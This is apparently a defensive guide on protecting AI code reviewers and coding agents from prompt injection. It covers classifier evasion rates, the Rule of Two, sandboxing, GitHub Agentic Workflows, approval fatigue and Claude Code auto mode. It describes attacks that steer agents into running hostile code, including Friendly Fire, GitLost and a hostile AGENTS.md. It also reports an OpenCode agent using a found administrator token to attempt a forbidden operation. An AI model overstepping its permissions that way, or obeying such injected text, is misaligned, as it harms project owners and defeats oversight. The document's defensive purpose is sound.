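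The ranking depends on how accurately the harness labels each source. In the attack on OpenAI's workflow for duplicate issues, the second run of Codex loaded the attacker's AGENTS.md as project guidance, so a model that ranked its sources perfectly could still have followed it. Restoration and owner review make the ranking more useful by making it more likely that a file loaded as guidance comes from the project.

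Code review also involves many harmless requests from low-ranked sources. A contributor may ask the reviewer to look closely at one function or to skip generated files, and a helpful reviewer would often comply. The model has to judge whether such a request fits its task, and an attacker can word a hostile request to look as if it does.

The survey also reports on two training methods. StruQ, which gives instructions and data separate channels, kept the attack success rate below 2%. That figure covers only attacks that were not optimised against StruQ, a condition the survey mentions in one place and omits in another. SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer safe responses over hostile ones, reduced the success rate from 96% to 2%. The survey does not give separate SecAlign figures for optimised and unoptimised attacks.

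Claude's refusals of hackerbot-claw's instructions are a real-world example of a model resisting an attack. Datadog Security Labs says training methods such as reinforcement learning help models recognise malicious intent, but expects that no model will ever be completely resistant.

### Classifiers that screen the input

A project can also run a classifier on incoming text before the assistant reads it. The classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that estimates whether the text contains an injection. If an injection seems likely, the harness can remove the text, stop the job or ask a person to look. The classifier doesn't need the assistant's tools or secrets, so misleading it does less direct harm than misleading the assistant.

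The survey compares how often attacks were originally reported to get past six detectors with how often adaptive attacks did. It attributes the adaptive-attack figures to Nasr and colleagues, whose attackers refined the text with automated methods such as random search and reinforcement learning.

| Detector | Attacks missed, as originally reported | Attacks missed under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
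| Protect AI | Under 5% | 93% |
| PromptGuard | Under 3% | 91% |
| PIGuard | Under 5% | 89% |
| TaskTracker | Under 8% | 85% |
| Instruction Detection | Under 12% | 82% |
| Model Armor | Under 10% | 78% |

A detector that does well on a standard collection of attacks may therefore have learned what those attacks look like. The results for PromptArmor are consistent with this. The survey quotes rates below 1% for both missed attacks and false alarms, but PromptArmor did far worse on the instruction files in the package study, where the attack text had to read like ordinary project guidance.

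Another system in the survey uses several cooperating agents to check inputs and outputs, and it stopped all 55 types of attack in its test. Even if those 55 were a random sample of attacks, the true failure rate could still be about 5%. The set of attacks was also fixed, so the test doesn't measure how well the system would resist an attacker who had studied it first.

Classifiers are still useful against crude attacks, which take little effort and probably make up a large share of attempts. They check only the text passed to them, so they can't stop a hook that runs at start-up or a hostile package the assistant downloads later.

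### Vendors' tests and the January 2026 survey

Anthropic's published injection results look much better than those in Narek Maloyan and Dmitry Namiot's January 2026 survey. In the test of Claude Opus 5 described earlier, 2.68% of the automated attacker's attempts succeeded, while the survey's abstract reports a success rate above 85% for adaptive attackers against state-of-the-art defences.

The gap is partly due to how success was measured. Anthropic's 2.68% is the share of attempts that succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 27 of 40 scenarios, or 67.5%. In adaptive tests, testers normally refine an attack and then record whether the refined version works, which is closer to the per-scenario measure. The two results differ far less when the per-scenario rate is used, although the attacks and systems were not the same.

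The number of attempts matters just as much when comparing models. After a hundred attempts, the success rate was 63.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 21.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. If both figures come from the same test, the risk fell by about two thirds from one model to the next. All three of these models have since been superseded, so a project should look for the result after many attempts in its own model's system card.

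Vendors also choose their own scenarios and attackers, and the result for Opus 5 describes a combination of models and safety filters.

#### How far to rely on the survey

The survey's 85% figure warrants even more caution. Maloyan and Namiot ran no attacks themselves and took their rates from other papers, after narrowing 183 search results to 78 sources. The six detectors in their table have an average miss rate of 86%, but only three of them exceed 85%. Elsewhere they put the success rate of adaptive attacks above 78% or above 90%. Their conclusion also uses "85%+" for the share of attack types that compromised at least one major platform, a measure that includes attacks that worked on only one product.

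The survey's abstract also mentions 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, while its list of contributions mentions 31 and 12. The survey misreports AIShellJack too, giving data theft as its most successful attack category at 84%. In the original study, 84% was the highest success rate for any codebase, and attacks that sent data out succeeded much less often. The survey rates Claude Code's vulnerability as "low" partly because it supposedly has no option to approve actions automatically, but Claude Code has a mode that skips all permission prompts.

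The survey's sources also end in December 2025, and the only vendor result it discusses is Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 blocked 88% of injections. The survey is therefore weak evidence about current models, and the 85% figure should not be used as the success rate against a current AI reviewer.

Its broader argument, that attackers who adapt do far better than fixed tests suggest, has stronger support from the package study of October 2026. To adapt their texts with less effort, Wang and colleagues had a language model imitate a coding assistant's whole session in a single response. They gave a candidate text credit if the malicious package's name appeared often enough anywhere in the imitated session, even if the final code didn't use it. When a text failed, another step analysed why and rewrote it. All this happened on the attacker's side, so a defender watching for failed attempts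 would have seen none of them.

Fewer injections succeed against a model that resists them better, so a project has good reason to prefer such a model. But even a model that never followed an injected instruction could not stop a hook or an MCP server that runs before the model receives any text. A false statement that contains no instruction may also affect the model's verdict, such as a description claiming that a change has already passed a security audit.

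## Defences that limit what a misled assistant can do

An AI reviewer that reads strangers' pull requests will sometimes read hostile text, and no model resists all of it. A project can limit the damage in advance by restricting the reviewer's access token permissions, running it in a container and limiting its network access. These restrictions hold whatever the model outputs. Where they would interfere with the work, vendors have the user or a second model approve each risky action. Approval has proved much less reliable than fixed restrictions, especially when users do it.

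### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for these limits. An agent should have "no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties in one session (a new session starts with an empty context window), Meta advises against letting the agent work unsupervised and wants a person or some other reliable check to approve what it does. The reasoning is that an attacker has to get text in, have the agent reach something valuable, and then get a result out or change something. Removing any one property stops the attack, even if the model fully obeys the attacker's text.

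The agents that leaked credentials in the vulnerability reports had all three properties. An assistant that reviews outside contributions has to read untrusted input and post comments, so the project must remove its access to sensitive information. This is a smaller restriction on a public project, where the source code is already public and the sensitive information is mostly credentials. In a private repository the code itself is sensitive, so the project would have to restrict communication instead, by making sure that comments reach only people already allowed to read the code and by blocking other connections.

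### A reviewer that breaks the rule, and a split design

A public project breaks the rule if it runs its reviewer as a single job on pull_request_target, with the project's secrets and a write token. The table compares this job with a design in which the agent reads the pull request and a separate, small ordinary program posts the result.

| | Single job | Split design: the agent | Split design: the posting program |
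|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-request text and changed files | Reads them | Reads them | Receives only the finished comment |
| Repository token | Can change code, issues and pull requests | Read-only | Can write comments |
| Key for the model | In the agent's own environment | In a separate proxy | None |
| Publishing and cloud credentials | Available | None | None |
| Shell commands | Any | None, or only in a sandbox | None |
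| Network | Open | The model proxy only | GitHub only |
| Approving or merging | Possible | Not possible | Not possible |

Suppose a stranger's description misleads the agent completely. The agent looks for the project's keys and finds none. It tries to change a file in the repository, and GitHub rejects the request because the token is read-only. It can't contact the attacker's server either. But it can still write a misleading comment, which the posting program will add to the pull request.

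Every AI reviewer needs at least one secret, the key to the model. The proxy keeps this key from the agent by adding it to the agent's requests before forwarding them. A misled agent could still waste the project's money on model use, but it couldn't copy the key.

The posting program still holds a token with write access, which may also let it edit other people's issues, as in RyotaK's report. This matters much less when a fixed program uses the token to post one comment on one pull request than when an agent decides how to use it.

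The separation would fail if the second step were another agent that read whatever the first had written. Hostile text could then pass from one session to the next, as it did through the AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's two-stage workflow. The first step should pass on only tightly limited output, and a program without a model should handle it.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent less severe results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. This gap is serious for an AI reviewer, because a false assurance that a change is safe may be all the attacker wants. The project can limit the damage by not counting the AI reviewer's verdict towards the approvals it requires for a merge.

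### Tokens, allowlists, sandboxes and networks

A token with narrow permissions is the most dependable of these limits, because GitHub enforces those permissions on its own servers, where nothing on the runner can change them. The main weakness is that people grant tokens more permissions than the job needs.

A short tool allowlist also works well. The four-command list in the hackerbot-claw case would have kept a misled Claude from editing files. Longer lists of permitted shell commands are hard to get right. Meged ran arbitrary code through an approved Git command, and *ParseGap* (2026) shows that the command an assistant's rules approve can differ from the one the shell runs. A purpose-built tool that can only post a comment is safer than a rule meant to recognise harmless commands.

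Many projects write their prohibitions in CLAUDE.md instead, where the harness does not enforce them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares such security rules with Claude Code's built-in controls. An automatic count found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, but human annotators confirmed only about a third of those matches, which would put the true figure nearer 6%. Some rules cannot have a matching control. For example, "Never commit secrets" concerns the content of a file, while permission rules match commands, paths and web domains.

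Enforcement matters even without an attacker, because assistants look for ways around obstacles. In one run described in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the OpenCode assistant tried a forbidden operation to clear a lock, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. An enforced gate denied the operation seven times. The run also supports keeping stray credentials out of an assistant's reach.

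A sandbox has to contain all of the assistant's tools. Microsoft obtained a key through a tool that ran outside the sandbox. Willison (2026) considers a sandbox with restricted network access the only safe way to run an agent that an attacker might target. Sandboxes can have flaws, so keeping secrets off the machine that runs them is still worthwhile. In November, Willison described an external sandbox that limits the agent to a list of permitted hosts and lets it make authenticated requests without holding the secret.

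Network limits stop an agent from sending data to an unknown server or downloading hostile code from one. But the agent usually needs some connections to do its work, and an attacker can misuse those, as Guan did by sending Copilot Agent's credentials out through GitHub. This connection would have been less dangerous if the agent had held no credentials and a separate job had handled its writes.

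### GitHub's Agentic Workflows

GitHub has built a product around this separation. A maintainer describes a task in a plain-language file, and a compiler turns it into a workflow with fixed permissions. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the designers assumed that an agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't and would misuse legitimate channels. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages of a run:

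1. A first job checks whether the person who triggered the run has the required role.
2. The next job cleans the incoming text. It removes links to unapproved sites, for instance, and cuts very long passages.
3. The agent runs in a container with read-only permissions. A firewall limits its connections, a proxy can hold the model key, and a gateway runs MCP servers in containers of their own.
4. The agent's proposed comments, issues or pull requests go into a buffer called SafeOutputs, and nothing appears on GitHub yet.
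5. A detection job examines the proposals. It uses a second AI agent, which cannot write to the repository and can only pass or fail them.
6. If they pass, separate jobs carry them out, each with only the write permission it needs. The maintainer can limit the kinds and number of changes, such as three pull requests per run.

This corrects the weaknesses that Guan found in Copilot Agent. The third, fourth and sixth stages limit the damage even if the attacker controls the agent completely. Cleaning the text is a weaker protection because, for example, it turns a hidden HTML comment into ordinary text that the model still receives. An attacker might also mislead the detection agent, but this would let through only changes that the write jobs permit.

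The default configuration excludes untrusted input, so in effect it does not review pull requests from outside contributors. On public repositories, the gateway shows the agent only content from owners, members and collaborators, unless the project sets a different level. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* adds that workflows triggered by pull requests do not run for forks unless the maintainer allows it. Trusted reviewers can admit individual items with a label. A project that wants every outside contribution reviewed automatically has to loosen both defaults and rely on the other layers of defence.

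GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains why the default filtering depends on who wrote a text, which attackers can't change by rewording it.

GitHub also lists what the design's security depends on, including the operating system's kernel, the container software, three privileged containers and the maintainer's configuration. Configuration is the most likely of these to fail. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack that Noma Security disclosed on 6 July 2026. A public issue steered an Agentic Workflow that could read private repositories and post public comments. The workflow therefore had all three of Meta's properties, even though it had only read access to the private code. A buffer for proposed comments can't stop such a workflow from leaking private material unless one of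 its checks recognises that material in a comment.

### How carefully people approve actions

On a developer's own machine, permission prompts are the usual alternative to fixed limits, and users approve nearly all of the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put it at 97% in August 2026. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests.

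Anthropic also reports a direct test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

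Anthropic published this result to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers had little reason to protect a machine that wasn't theirs. Developers working on their own projects would probably catch more dangerous commands, but even if they caught three times as many as the testers, they would catch fewer than half as many as the classifier.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some actions this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who review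 code carefully therefore don't seem to review actions more carefully. Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who reported none), perhaps because people who rely heavily on agents also hear more about their failures. The answers were self-reported and the sample wasn't meant to be representative, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

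Fatigue is a likely cause. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that asking for approval more often can reduce safety. Someone who has approved three hundred routine actions may approve a dangerous one without reading it, which is less likely after only five requests.

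Sometimes even an attentive user can't tell what an approval request will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports and finds 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. In another 80 or so, the user had turned prompts off. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a worse case, GhostApproval, which the security company Wiz published in July. When any of the six affected tools asked for approval at all, its prompt named a harmless file while the assistant wrote to a sensitive one.

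Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether writing rules in advance helps people stop an agent from exceeding their requests. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided on each action separately approved about 40% of those seven. In a second group, who wrote standing rules first, about 60% went through. This group had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway, and they usually approved. The experiment doesn't cover coding, but it suggests that a rule protects people mainly when it allows or blocks an action without asking them, as a tool allowlist on a CI runner has to.

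### Approval by a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action. According to Anthropic's March account, the classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude requests, but not Claude's explanations or the content of files and web pages. Hostile text in a repository therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and Claude's explanations can't influence its decisions. A separate probe scans what Claude reads and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project without running the classifier.

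The decision has two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and the model then reasons about the blocked actions and releases those it finds harmless. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage reduced wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also let through more of the dangerous actions.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, March 2026 | 52 | 17% |
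| Artificial attempts to send data out, March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers, August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier, August 2026 | Not given | 7% |

The first row comes closest to everyday use, but with only 52 cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic writes that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had turned permissions off, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, which its own figures suggest few people do.

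Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier's effect, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the same models ran with no permission checks. The attacks were also developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The effect of such a check is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Codex's similar Auto-review mode reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

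An attacker who studies auto mode can do far better. Adlam reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode* that in August 2026 Johann Rehberger got hostile code past auto mode with Claude Opus 5 in three or four of five runs for each variant of the attack. In some runs Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the hostile process, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

Despite this, most people now use auto mode. By 12 November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so by default the assistant no longer asks before running most commands. Non-interactive runs, such as those in CI jobs, still start in manual mode. If a project turns on auto mode for them, repeated blocks end the run because the harness has no user to ask.

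### Friendly Fire

The Friendly Fire attack tested automatic approval on a task very close to code review. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published it on 8 July 2026. They added files to a copy of an ordinary open-source library and asked each assistant to test the library's security. The library's documentation presented a hostile program as the project's usual security check. The assistants examined the program, judged it safe and ran it without asking the user.

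AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* gives the conditions.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 | 0.142.4 |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| Approval | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| Set-up | Linux, no added hooks, plugins, MCP servers or settings | The same |

Khlaaf and Milanov developed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. They repeated it "numerous times, with success" but give no success rate. In some runs, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 detected something inconsistent about the added files but still ran the program.

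Anthropic's default rules for auto mode block code from outside repositories, so the classifier should have stopped this. It may have failed because it never receives the contents of files. Without them, running a project's own security check looks like part of a security test the user requested. Withholding the files protects the classifier from hostile text but also prevents it from seeing evidence of an attack.

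The attack fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies on security reports. AI Now contacted both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce it, but says neither replied. The tested versions are now old, and Anthropic's August account of its improvements to auto mode doesn't mention the attack, so it is unclear whether the attack still works.

AI Now advises against letting any agent read untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. It doesn't consider sandboxes sufficient, citing two past flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. It also expects tired users to approve the hostile program as readily as a classifier would. This advice is stricter than the Rule of Two, which would permit a reviewer to run code on an isolated machine without secrets. The stricter advice makes sense for critical infrastructure. For an ordinary public project, an attacker who escaped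 from a temporary machine with no credentials and no open network would gain little, and Friendly Fire did not attempt an escape.

### A command that fetches its content later

Mozilla's 0DIN team demonstrated a different weakness of approval on 25 June 2026. eWEEK's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes how Claude Code was asked to set up a project from a repository that looked clean. The routine set-up steps led the assistant to fetch hostile content from elsewhere and run it, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* describes three levels of indirection, each made of steps that seemed innocuous. An attacker would have gained the developer's secrets, keys and code.

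The hostile content wasn't in the repository, so neither a scanner nor a careful human reviewer could have found it. Anyone who approved the command would have approved only its visible text, and the attacker could later change what it fetched. Limiting network access addresses the cause, as long as the limit covers every kind of connection and not only web pages. Running the assistant on a machine with nothing worth stealing also addresses it.

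The demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed. An assistant also has more reason to run such steps when setting up a project than when reviewing a diff. But a reviewer that installs a contributor's dependencies before running the tests is in much the same position.

### What the limits cost

Each of these limits has drawbacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested two models that narrowed an agent's permissions automatically for each task. In 11% of tasks, one model removed a permission that the agent needed, and the other did so in 21%. Sandboxes must be configured for each new capability, and Anthropic notes that anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. GitHub describes keeping secrets from agents as a fundamental trade-off between security and usefulness,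 because coding work needs compilers, scripts and much of the machine's existing set-up.

A reviewer without tools will probably find fewer bugs, although nobody seems to have published a count of the bugs that the same reviewer finds with and without them. But a reviewer can keep most of its tools under the Rule of Two, which restricts what an agent can reach and change.

| What the reviewer wants to do | How it can do so safely | What the project loses |
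|---|---|---|
| Read the surrounding code | Read-only access | Almost nothing |
| Run the contributor's tests | A sandbox or separate job without secrets or open network access | Tests that need private services |
| Install packages | A prepared copy of approved packages | New dependencies, until someone adds them |
| Look up documentation | A short list of permitted sites | Some useful pages |
| Correct a bug | A proposed patch that a person merges | Speed |

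Running the tests needs the most care because the code that Zhu and colleagues planted often succeeded at this step. The reviewer should also treat the test output as untrusted text.

The upkeep will be too much for some small projects. These projects can give the reviewer the diff and read access to the code, but no shell. The reviewer will then miss faults that appear only when the code runs, though the project's ordinary tests, run in a job without secrets, may catch some of them.
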